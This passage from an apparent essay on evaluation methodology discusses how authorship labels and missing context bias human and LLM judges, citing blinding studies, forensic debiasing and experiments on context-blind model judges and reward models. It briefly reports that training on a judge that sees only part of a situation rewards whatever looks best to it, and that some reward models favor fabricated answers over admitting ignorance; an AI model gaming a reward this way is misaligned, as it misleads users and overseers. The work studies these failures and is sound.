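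The question to the stand-in should not assume that tailoring is good. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) asked nine graduate students to select the reply that was "more personalized and useful". That wording puts a generic reply at a disadvantage, even if the user would have liked it better. The memory study told participants that the replies differed in how they used memory, which may have drawn attention to that difference, but asked only which reply they would prefer to receive. A stand-in for Maria could similarly answer, "Which reply would Maria rather get?"

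Judges who stand in for the requester should resemble them in the ways that affect judgment, so a working developer should stand in for a developer. They should also judge fewer and shorter items in a session than the graduate students did, and answer one overall question before any detailed ones.

Finally, the requester should judge a sample of the same pairs, so that the organizers can see how often the two agree. If requesters match their own stable preferences 80% of the time, as the rough calculation above suggests, even a stand-in who always identified those preferences would agree with only 80% of the requester's verdicts. One who made mistakes as often as the requester would agree with 68%. A rate close to 50% would mean that the briefing had left out something important or that the stand-in couldn't use it.

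## Hiding the source while showing the context

A stand-in who has read Maria's correspondence can judge the two replies properly, but can often also tell who wrote them. Organizers may then be tempted to withhold the context to keep the source hidden, or to stop hiding the source. Withholding the context leads to the errors already described. Experiments with labels show what can happen when judges know the source.

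### What a label does to a verdict

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had crowd workers choose between texts by people and texts by three language models. The workers compared encyclopedia introductions for readability, news summaries for relevance and clarity, and persuasive texts for how well they supported an argument. Some workers saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often they chose the text that a person had actually written. Each figure is based on 1,800 judgments.

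| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive texts | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

True labels raised the human text's share by about 15 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22. (The abstract's figure of "over 30%" expresses the rise as a proportion of the unlabeled score.)

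The workers who judged summaries could read the full article, yet the gap between true and swapped labels was 37 points for summaries, the largest of the three. Showing judges the context therefore doesn't stop a label from swaying them. But the typical worker spent only about four minutes on an article and two summaries, and more careful readers might rely less on the label.

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found a smaller effect in people and a large one in models. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of the retellings. 556 people and 13 models chose the passage that better matched a named style.

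| Judges | Chose GPT-4, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Gap between true and swapped | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points | 0.28 |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points | 0.70 |

Cohen's h measures the distance between two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gaps in Zhu and colleagues' experiments are between 0.65 and 0.78.

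The labels in the Queneau experiment named both Queneau and his translator, so some people may have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, using only model judges, and found a similar bias. The models chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 9 of 39 runs when they knew its source and in 35 of 39 when they thought a person had written it. They also changed their reasons to suit the label. One model complained of "standard English with occasional slang" when it knew GPT-4 had written the text, and praised the same text as natural when it thought a person had.

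One exercise suggests a limit to the effect in people. The writer had to avoid the letter *e*, and GPT-4's version contained nine of them. People chose it 12 times out of 31 with true labels and 6 times out of 33 when the label credited it to a human. Models chose it more often when it was credited to a human, 23 times out of 36 compared with 11 out of 38 with true labels. The numbers are small, but people may be harder to sway when the task gives them a definite rule to check. The agreement about Maria's regional slides is such a rule, whereas whether a summary is "relevant and clear" is largely a matter of opinion.

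Knowing the source can help a judge. In the leave policy example, it gave the judge a reason to trust a tailored page, but the judge needed that trust only because they couldn't see who the page was for. Showing the context therefore removes one of the best reasons for revealing the source.

### How the context gives the source away

Context can reveal who wrote a text when the text includes details that only one of the writers could have known. Suppose a company compares an assistant that can read Maria's earlier emails with one that can read only her latest message. A judge who has read the earlier thread will know which assistant wrote "No regional slides, as agreed". If the company instead compares her colleague with a chatbot that has no access to the thread, the same words point to the colleague. In a reply to a patient, a name, a recent test result or a remark about the last visit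 can also reveal the writer.

Judges can also identify the colleague's email by its style, because the thread contains the colleague's earlier emails. A judge who has just read several brusque ones will probably recognize another.

Organizers could remove everything that gives a hint. The two replies to Maria might then read:

- **First reply:** "Of course! You'll have the slides by noon on Wednesday. Let me know if anything else would help."
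- **Second reply:** "Will do, by Wednesday noon."

The source is now harder to guess, but it is also harder to tell which reply is better. Neither reply shows whether its writer remembered the agreement, so even a judge who has read the whole thread can compare only the replies' tone, and would probably choose the first. Salinas and colleagues' rule against mentioning a professor's own lectures had a similar effect on the law answers.

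How much a leak matters depends on what the judge believes about the possible writers. Learning that one of two unnamed AI assistants had access to the thread may do little harm, because few judges have strong feelings about that. Learning that one writer is a person and the other a machine is more serious, as the label experiments show. A leak is probably also more serious if the judge works for the company that makes one of the systems.

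Giving both writers the same context makes the comparison fairer, and a detail from the thread no longer shows which of them had read it. Organizers can't do this when testing whether access to the thread makes an assistant better, but both writers are then usually AI systems, so revealing which one read the thread is less dangerous.

### When judges see through the blinding

Judges may also recognize a source from its length or style. Krichevsky and colleagues had three doctors compare GPT-3.5's answers to 70 medication queries with those of the hospital's drug information service. The researchers removed the labels, put the answers in random order, and deleted giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence". The doctors still identified the chatbot's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases, and they preferred the service's answer in 69, 68 and 70.

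The researchers acknowledge that the evaluators were in effect unblinded. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words and the physicians' 77, and the doctors evaluating them may have known from Ayers and colleagues' study that chatbots tend to write more. These doctors were also co-authors, so they had a stake in the paper.

It is hard to say how much their knowledge affected the result, because the chatbot's answers really were worse. One described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The most experienced doctor found factual errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers and 12 of the physicians'. But this doctor also preferred the physician's answer in all 31 cases where the doctor noticed no error in the chatbot's. Those chatbot answers may have been too vague to help the patient, or the doctor may have marked them down because a chatbot wrote them.

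For a rough estimate, suppose that believing a text to be AI-written lowers its chance of winning by b percentage points, and believing it to be human-written raises it by the same amount. If judges identify the source correctly in a fraction g of cases, the AI's win rate changes by b(1 − 2g). Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that b is about 15 to 20 points. If g is close to 1, a chatbot that would otherwise win half its comparisons would win about 30% to 35% of them.

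The chatbot in Hannover won between 0% and 3% of the time. Unless the doctors were far more prejudiced than the crowd workers, the physicians' answers were probably better, although the size of their lead is unreliable. The result is also weak evidence about current systems, since GPT-3.5 was already behind OpenAI's best model when the researchers tested it in 2023.

Other judges have found it much harder to identify the source. Workers in Zhu and colleagues' study guessed correctly about 50% of the time for introductions and persuasive texts and 57% of the time for summaries. After nearly 1,500 responses, the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that its readers averaged just under 60% when they tried to tell ChatGPT's opening sentences for news stories from published ones.

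Length may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues told the models to match the length of the human texts, and the averages were fairly close, while the Hannover researchers set no limit. The studies also differed in their judges and subjects, but giving both writers the same length limit is an easy precaution. Organizers should set the limit before anyone writes, because shortening a finished text may remove what made it good.

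### Asking judges to guess the source

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking judges to guess the source, but asking too early can bias their verdicts. Zhu and colleagues' workers had to guess which text was human-written before they gave a preference, which may have made them think more about the source.

In *AI and beauty*, Wageman, who had taught English for eight years, describes taking a 2026 *New York Times* quiz that asked readers to choose between human and AI passages. Wageman preferred the AI passage in the first pair but suspected that AI had written it, and so voted for the other. After that, Wageman kept trying to detect the AI and could no longer concentrate on either passage. The first vote was therefore based on a guess about who wrote the passages and went against Wageman's own preference.

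*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) used a better order. Participants first rated moral arguments by people and by a language model. The researchers then asked who they thought had written the arguments, without mentioning AI, and only seven participants (2.5%) suspected that a machine had written some of them. Finally, the researchers revealed that some passages were AI-written and asked participants to identify them. The open question measures how much judges suspected while they were rating. They may be much better at spotting the source when they try, which is what the final test measures.

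Judges who are asked to guess the source after every pair will start looking for clues from the second pair onward. It is better to collect all the verdicts first and then ask for guesses on a sample of the pairs. Judges should be able to answer "no idea", and should say how sure they are and what revealed the source. The organizer can use their reasons to decide what to fix, since a length limit will help if judges noticed the length but not if they recognized a reference to Tuesday's meeting.

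Confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024) lists experiments with faces, videos, artworks, poems and other texts in which people felt very certain about the source but guessed little better than chance. A confident wrong guess can still sway a verdict. If wrong and right guesses are equally common, their effects on the overall win rate roughly cancel out, but the guesses still make individual verdicts less reliable.

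The formula above shows when judges' guesses about the source could change the result. Suppose judges identify an AI assistant's replies correctly 70% of the time, and the assistant wins 46% of comparisons with human writers. If b is 15 to 20 points, the guesses could have lowered its win rate by 6 to 8 points, so it might have won a properly blind comparison. If it had won only 25%, the guesses would be very unlikely to account for the loss.

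Organizers should not discard the verdicts of judges who guessed correctly. Those judges may have read most closely, and a judge who recognized the colleague from "as agreed" also noticed why that reply was better. The verdict can also influence the guess, because someone who likes a text may conclude that a person wrote it. It is safer to report win rates separately for right guesses, wrong guesses and "no idea", and to treat a large difference as a warning. To measure the effect of the source itself, organizers can give randomly chosen judges true or swapped labels on a small set of pairs, as Zhu and colleagues did, and explain the deception afterwards.

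### When the author matters

Some people object to such blind comparisons because they think the author is part of what makes a text worth reading. Much of the argument concerns literature. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* describes a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people tried to tell AI-generated poems from poems by well-known poets. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. According to Wageman, most of the readers had little background in poetry, and they rated the AI poems higher unless they knew AI had written them.

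Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for machine-made incoherence. Read goes further and argues that many blind preference tests are really detection tests. On this view, people want to prefer human writing, so they choose the text that sounds human to them, and the AI text wins because they guess wrong.

This describes some readers, but it probably can't explain much of the overall preference. With 46.6% correct guesses, the formula gives the AI an advantage of only about 1 point. Zhu and colleagues' results for summaries are also evidence against this explanation. Workers correctly identified the human summary 57% of the time but preferred it only 45% of the time, so in at least 12% of judgments they chose the summary they believed was the machine's.

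The same issue arose in a much older experiment, in which the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the poets' names and asked for their opinions. He discussed the results in *Practical Criticism* (1929). A reader commenting on Read's essay says the students consistently preferred the mediocre poems and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent, and concludes that removing the names had made real judgment impossible.

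A respected name gives readers a reason to believe that a strange line has a purpose and to reread it. Similarly, a trusted source gives a judge a reason to believe that a tailored page fits its context. Wageman finished two difficult novels by Cormac McCarthy but would have given up on them if they had seemed AI-written, because difficulty in an AI text is presumably just a mistake.

But the experiment also supports hiding the names. If students can admire a difficult poem only when they know someone famous wrote it, they may be admiring the poet's reputation. People in Haverals and Martin's experiment were more likely to choose GPT-4's passages when those passages were labeled as Queneau's.

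A *New York Times* quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, with five pairs of short passages, revived the argument in March 2026. The LessWrong post *Problems with AI prose* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 received an excerpt by a well-known writer and wrote its own version. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the AI passages.

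The LessWrong post gives results for each pair, and these are less clear-cut. The human passage received 50% of the votes for McCarthy, 51% for Ursula K. Le Guin, 35% for the astronomer Carl Sagan, 56% for Hilary Mantel and 52% for the poet Elizabeth Bishop. The AI averaged only about 51%, and without the Sagan pair it would have lost by 48% to 52%. The 54% probably counts people who chose the AI passage in at least three of the five pairs.

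mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, objected that AI had chosen the human samples in the quiz and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognize one of them. FlowingData (2026) noted that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expected longer ones to favor human writers.

The quiz also hid the context. McCarthy's passage is a speech by a character in *Blood Meridian*, and Wageman, who had not read the novel, stumbled over a sentence because "no one speaks like this". A reader who knew the character could judge whether the odd phrasing suited him. Claude didn't have to fit its passage into a novel, so it could write something that worked on its own. The quiz therefore favored text that didn't depend on context the reader couldn't see.

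The quiz did ask people which passage they liked better, and their answers are evidence about how short passages read to strangers. Read, who calls it a deeply defective experiment, still thinks most people probably find well-prompted AI prose better to read. Experienced readers can also find merit in it. The LessWrong post criticizes all five AI passages, but one commenter defends the AI's alternative to the Mantel passage at length for its layers of meaning.

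The two sides are largely answering different questions. A blind comparison can show which passage people prefer on its own, but only a comparison with names can show which book they would rather buy. A publisher needs the comparison with names, because buyers will see the name on the cover. A hospital that wants correct advice about medication should care mostly about the blind comparison. For a condolence letter or an apology, most people would think it matters who wrote it.

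Who wrote the reply matters a little even in Maria's case. When her colleague writes "Will do", it is a promise to prepare the slides. If an assistant sends the same words and the colleague never sees them, it's possible that nobody will prepare them. But this problem applies to both replies, and the company can solve it by requiring the colleague to approve whatever the assistant writes, so it is not a reason to tell judges who wrote which reply before they compare them.

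### Sorting the information

Forensic scientists have a similar problem, because information about a suspect can change what an examiner sees in the evidence. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes how, after the Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners wrongly declared with complete certainty that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. They had compared the print with Mayfield's without first analyzing each one separately, and the examiners who checked the match already knew their colleague's conclusion.

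*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) recommends keeping irrelevant information away from examiners where possible and controlling the order in which they receive the rest. *Letter to the Editor- Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) sets out a method for controlling that order, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner analyzes and documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. In a later version, laboratories consider how relevant each piece of information is, how open it is to interpretation, and how strongly it could push the examiner toward a conclusion.

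Quigley-McBride and colleagues give examples of information rated from 1 to 5 for biasing power and for irrelevance to the examiner's task. A suspect's confession gets the highest rating on both. The suspect's fingerprint gets a 4 for biasing power, but the examiner can't do the comparison without it. The same fact can be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another. The type of crime matters a great deal to someone analyzing bloodstains but not to someone comparing fingerprints.

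Organizers of text comparisons can sort information with two questions. Could this fact change which text is better for its reader, if nobody knew who had written either one? And does it make one writer more likely than the other? For the replies to Maria, the answers might look like this:

| Information | Could it change the choice? | Does it point to the writer? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
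| The agreement about regional figures | Yes | Somewhat | Put it in the brief |
| "As agreed" in the second reply | Yes | Yes | Leave it in |
| The colleague's earlier emails | Possibly | Yes, by their style | Summarize them first, and show them after the first verdict |
| A signature or a "written with AI" notice | No | Yes | Remove it |
| Emails about an unrelated project | No | Possibly | Leave them out |
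| The names of the writers | Usually not | Yes | Withhold them, or reveal them last if authorship matters |

When the judge needs a fact that also helps reveal the source, the organizer should include it but can present it in a less revealing form. For example, the organizer can state that Maria and her colleague agreed to leave out the regional figures, without showing the judge any of the colleague's writing.

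Organizers can remove a notice such as "written with AI" to compare the replies themselves, even if the real reader will see it. They should restore it if they want to know how Maria would react to the whole message.

### Staged disclosure

A summary may omit something important, so a stand-in for Maria should eventually see the relevant correspondence. In staged disclosure, judges record one verdict before seeing it and another afterward. The organizer keeps both verdicts, which preserves the judges' first, better-blinded opinion.

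1. Give both writers the same task, length limit and format. Give them the same context as well, unless the evaluation is meant to compare access to context.
2. Have a coordinator who will not judge the texts sort the information and write one brief for each pair. The brief should draw on the correspondence and avoid echoing the wording of either reply. Maria should approve it before she sees them.
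3. Have the coordinator remove signatures and similar labels from both texts, keep a record of each deletion, and change nothing else.
4. Ask judges to read the brief and both texts, choose one, and give a reason. They should finish all the pairs before seeing any of the more revealing material, since one look at the colleague's emails could give away the source in every later pair.
5. Ask a few randomly chosen judges to guess the sources, and leave them out of the next round. Show the others the more revealing material and ask for a second verdict and what, if anything, changed their minds.
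6. If authorship matters, reveal the sources and ask for a final verdict.

Organizers should decide in advance which verdict will count. If the new material bears on the task, the second verdict should normally count, because the judges know more. If the judges learn only who wrote the texts, the first verdict should count unless the evaluation is partly about authorship. The judges' reasons help with difficult cases. "The thread shows they agreed to drop those slides" is a good reason to switch, while "this sounds like the colleague" is a sign that the source has leaked.

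In forensics, linear sequential unmasking limits how far examiners may change their first analysis after seeing the suspect's material, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. Judges of text should instead be free to change their minds completely when they learn something about the context, because a reply that looked better without it may be plainly wrong.

Changing the order in which judges see information also doesn't protect them from bias on its own. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, describe their experiment with 308 laypeople, who estimated how likely a fictional offender was to commit another crime. Irrelevant details about the case biased the estimates just as much when participants saw them after using a standard scoring tool as when they saw them before. Critics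 replied that examiners should never see irrelevant information. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that psychologists often have little guidance on what is irrelevant.

For text comparisons, this suggests that a verdict given after judges learn the source will be biased, even if the source is the last thing they learn. Organizers should ask for that verdict only if they need it, and should never let it replace the one judges gave before learning the source.

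In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), participants decided how people with a single gunshot wound had died. They tended to rely more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, and changed conclusions based on the autopsy to match the circumstances. This could be bias, or it could be good judgment, since the autopsy contributed relatively little to the answer in these cases. Recording people's conclusions before and after they learn the circumstances shows how much the new information changed them, and someone who knows the facts can then check whether the changes made the conclusions more accurate.

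### When readers will lack the context too

Sometimes a judge should not have the context, because the text's readers won't have it either. A safety notice has to make sense to someone who has just walked in, and a help page has to work for a customer who knows nothing about the discussions behind it. If the manager's leave policy page is for the whole company, a judge who knows only the intended audience is well placed to compare a general page with one for payroll staff.

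A judge who already knows the background can even be worse at spotting a missing explanation, because they may fill it in without noticing. Suppose Maria forwards the second reply to a new manager who has never heard of the double counting. "No regional slides, as agreed" would puzzle the manager, and "I've left out the regional slides because one office's responses were counted twice" would be much better. A judge who hasn't read the thread is more likely to notice the difference.

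Such a judge still needs to know who the readers are and what they will use the text for. Someone also has to check the facts, since a clear explanation of the missing slides is no use if it gives the wrong reason. One judge, who knows only what the new manager knows, can choose the clearer reply, and another, who has read the thread, can check whether it is true.

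## Deciding what a model judge must be shown

A person judging the replies to Maria can ask to see the earlier thread, but a model judge usually can't, because it works from a single prompt. Whoever writes that prompt therefore decides how much context the judge sees, often for thousands of comparisons at once.

The most detailed evidence on this decision comes from experiments that Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho published in October 2026. They kept the judge the same and varied only what they showed it.

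### The same judge with and without the source

The experiments used seven public datasets with errors that people had marked or a program could check. A judge read each text once alone or, in some datasets, with the question, and once with the material the text had to respect added, such as the article being summarized. The model, the rest of the prompt and the scoring stayed the same, so any consistent difference came from the added material.

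In one test, three judges had to quote every error in 300 answers that AI assistants had written from retrieved passages. Fifty of the answers contained no errors. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a judge found with the share of its reported errors that were correct. A perfect judge would score 1.

| Judge | Without the passages | With the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
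| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus, the strongest judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but scored well below it when only Gemini had the passages. Opus also gained the most from the passages, so a better judge may be worth paying for once it has the context.

On a second dataset, the same judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims they caught and the share of supported claims they accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

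Without the source, the judges often found fault with good text. They flagged 73% to 80% of the text in the error-free answers, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the passages. In a dataset of news summaries, Gemini caught 93% of the faulty sentences without the article but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences but caught somewhat fewer of the faulty ones.

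An organizer who counted only the errors caught would miss this problem. Under one scoring rule, a judge got credit for an error whenever it quoted text that overlapped it. Gemini got credit for 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it, because a judge that quotes almost everything will overlap almost every error.

Examining the answer more closely did not make up for lacking the source. Adding a check for contradictions within each answer lowered the share of errors found from 65% to 30%, because the answers were usually consistent with themselves even when they contradicted the passages. Given the source, even a small program that only checks whether one statement follows from another caught about as many errors as Gemini, with a quarter fewer false alarms. But when summaries paraphrased their source, the program wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones.

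All of these experiments measured how well a judge finds errors in one text, not which of two texts it prefers. A judge that finds fault with most of a good text has little reason to choose it over a bad one and may decide by length or tone instead, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this. Comparing two texts could also help the judge. If one reply to Maria promises regional slides and the other leaves them out "as agreed", the judge can at least see where the replies disagree, even if it can't tell which is right.

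The researchers wrote down 83 specific predictions and tested 81. Of those, 50 went in the expected direction, but only 32 met the targets the researchers had set. Outsiders can't confirm when the researchers wrote the predictions. The predictions that held up were mostly about simple differences between judges that saw the source and judges that didn't. Most of the numerical predictions, which came from a theory of control systems, failed.

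The source also helped much less on some tasks. For summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. When Gemini could see the English source, it found 7 percentage points fewer errors in translations into German and 11 points fewer in translations into Russian.

### How much to show, and in what form

Showing the judge the full source can be expensive, and in at least one test it was mostly unnecessary. For 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Gemini found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the researchers' target. When they removed those sentences and kept the other 89% of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

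Selecting context sentences by what a text claims may miss information the text leaves out. If a reply to Maria said only "You'll have everything by noon on Wednesday", this method could miss the messages about regional figures because the reply doesn't mention them. In a pairwise evaluation, organizers can reduce this risk by selecting passages relevant to the request or to either text, and showing the judge the same selection for both.

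Adding irrelevant documents did less harm than supplying the wrong source. When the true source was placed among ten unrelated documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by 5 points. But when the researchers replaced the true source with the source for a different answer, false alarms rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when the judge had no source. If an organizer's software attached the wrong thread to Maria's email, the judge might do better with no thread.

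Showing a model judge the question without the background material may make it more likely to flag correct answers as wrong. On a set of factual questions, Gemini wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the questions. When it saw the background material as well, it flagged 15%. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and mark down answers that didn't match, although the first two prompts also differed in wording. Most pairwise evaluations have to show the judge the request, which is a reason to include the background material too.

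Reference answers helped on one kind of task and did harm on another, as these balanced accuracies show:

| What the judge saw | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A good summary can include facts that the reference summary leaves out. The judge apparently treated many such facts as errors, even though it could have found them in the article. A reference is enough to judge answers to a question with one correct answer. But emails and reports are more like summaries, so a sample reply to Maria would probably lead the judge to underrate other good replies.

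Small changes to the prompt also affected the judge's accuracy. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. In one analysis, stating the specific requirements for an answer removed more false alarms than showing either the question or the source. Asking the judge to restate a long document before judging a summary of it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665.

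### What happens when a system acts on the reports

Developers often pass a judge's complaints back to the system for revision. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that contained 1,664 checkable requirements, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Gemini critiqued each response, the model that had written the response revised it, and a program counted how many requirements the new version met. For comparison, the researchers also had the models revise their responses without a critique. They repeated the experiment with 300 factual questions and 300 arithmetic problems.

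| | Requirements met | Questions correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a report from a judge without the context | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a report from a judge with the context | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a report from a perfect checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the first task, the writers did worse with the context-blind judge's reports than with no reports. They fixed about as many missed requirements with the reports (90) as without them (98), but they broke 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 without the reports. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the writers broke the other 146 while changing something else.

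The damage grew with each round. In a test with 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Acting on only the judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage by about 60%.

This judge had less information than most judges in real use, because it saw neither the user's request nor the requirements. In a more realistic follow-up, it saw the request but not the requirements, as if a developer had put them in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a system receives before any user's message. With only the requirements hidden, the judge's reports lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, about two-thirds of the 12-point drop when it saw only the response. On the same responses, the instruction to revise raised that share by about 6 points.

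In arithmetic, by contrast, the bare instruction to revise did the most harm. The researchers suggest that a writer can check a response against the instructions, but has nothing further to consult about a finished calculation and may change a correct answer just because someone asked for a revision.

The benefit of an informed judge also varied. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, reports based on the context raised results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points, while reports without it lowered them by 4 to 9 points.

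The writers were Llama 3.1 8B and, on the first task only, Qwen3 14B. A stronger model might reject a complaint that contradicts its instructions. A developer can check this by comparing revisions based on the judge's feedback with revisions based on a bare instruction to revise, and should measure the results with something other than that judge.

### From revision to training

These experiments changed individual responses but not the writers. Training on preferences changes how a system responds to later requests, so context-blind judgments could do more lasting harm if used in training. This is an inference, because Kumar and colleagues did not train a system on their judges' verdicts.

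*When Your AIs Deceive You* showed theoretically that training on the preferences of a judge who sees only part of the situation rewards whatever looks best to that judge. The harm may be smaller in practice, since many requests don't depend on anything hidden from the judge and developers also train systems in other ways.

Developers usually use a collection of preferences to build a preference model, often called a reward model, and then train the system to score well on it, instead of asking a judge about every text the system writes during training. If the reward model never learned to use the context, giving the system the context may not help.

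*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a test of how well model judges use context to compare responses. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, each with the documents needed to choose between them. A response supported by the documents beats an unsupported one. If the documents don't contain the answer, the better response says so. When both responses are supported, the more complete one wins, and if they are equally complete, the more concise one does.

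Training with documents made a large difference on this test. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained four fairly small reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers with the documents behind them. The models chose the better response in 70.0% to 75.5% of the test pairs. After training on answer pairs without the documents, they scored only 52.3% to 56.9% (guessing would score 50%). Pitis and colleagues found a similar gap between giving their preference model the context and withholding it, on comparisons where the context always determined which response was better.

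Four reward models that other developers had trained on general preferences did much worse than guessing on the part of the test where the documents did not contain the answer. They preferred the response that admitted this in only 8.0% to 31.2% of cases. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would often earn a higher score for making something up. Coman and colleagues blame a similar weakness in other judges on training data that lacked examples of justified refusals, so missing context may be only part of the cause.

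Their own models did better on these cases, getting 66.4% to 82.8% correct. But the researchers built the training pairs to reward much the same qualities as the test, so the models might do worse elsewhere. They also didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, so the effect on one remains an inference.

Judges that have the documents can still choose badly. Xu and colleagues had 20 models compare each pair of responses in both orders and counted a choice as correct only if the model picked the better one both times. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 55.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the better answer to a question was the more concise one, o1 scored 15.3%. Accuracy also generally fell as the documents got longer. These models are old, and current ones are probably much better, but an organizer should still test whether a judge uses the context it receives.

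### When more information helps less

Context helps a judge most when it supplies information that the judge lacks and needs for the verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) asked four judges how likely a programming contest was to accept each of 517 submitted programs. For most programs, the judges could also see part of the programmer's earlier conversation with AI tools about the problem.

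The researchers measured how often a judge ranked an accepted program above a rejected one, where guessing would score 50%. Showing the judge the conversation raised this figure from 62% to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 75% to 82% for GPT-5.2. It made no detectable difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The problem statement mattered more than the conversation. In an earlier version of the experiment, the judges saw only an identifier for each problem. Replacing it with the full statement improved all four judges' scores by 13 to 30 points when they could also see the conversation, and clearly improved three judges' scores when they couldn't. This makes sense because whether a program is correct depends on the problem and the code, not on how the programmer arrived at it. The judges scored single programs, so the effects may differ in size for pairwise comparisons.

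Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found a similar pattern when 13 judges decided whether users' requests were safe. The researchers added short explanations of slang and events in the requests. The explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06 on 194 English requests with references from after July 2024. They did not consistently help on requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges already understood the regional terms.

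The same study suggests that judges may not follow house rules that organizers put in the prompt. When the researchers changed the safety policy in a way that should have reversed more than 15% of the verdicts, the judges changed only about 5%. The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they mostly relied on what they had learned in training. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", while keeping the same rules, more than doubled their response to the new policies.

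A judge that has learned to favor warm, thorough emails might similarly ignore a company's rule that replies must be brief. Asking the judge which reply follows the rule before asking which is better overall might help, but Alloula and colleagues did not test pairwise comparisons.

More information can also shift verdicts toward the more generic text. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took 26 early research ideas and compared the next version that each idea's authors tested and published with an untested rewrite that a language model produced in a single attempt. The same model had put the authors' version into a standard format and left out the results.

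A judge that saw only the two texts preferred the authors' version overall in 13 pairs and the untested rewrite in 10. In the other three, its choice depended on the order of the texts. The judge was not shown what testing had found, but the narrow result doesn't prove it chose wrongly, since a tested idea isn't necessarily better than an untested one. The rewrites were also longer, averaging 641 words compared with 504.

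On novelty, the judge favored the authors' version by 19 pairs to 3. When a judge could also search for earlier research, that lead shrank to 13 to 9. Some of the authors' claims may have been less original than they appeared. But several of the rewrites' claims were so general that the search found nothing to compare them with, and the judge accepted them. Li and Chen recommend that a judge record such claims as unsupported. The lead could have shrunk by chance, and the study used too few pairs to show how often a judge accepts claims this general.

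### What can sway the judge

Some material contains more about others' opinions than about the task. This is often true of the discussion among several AI agents before one of them gives the final answer. If the organizer shows the judge the whole discussion, the judge might react to what the other agents said.

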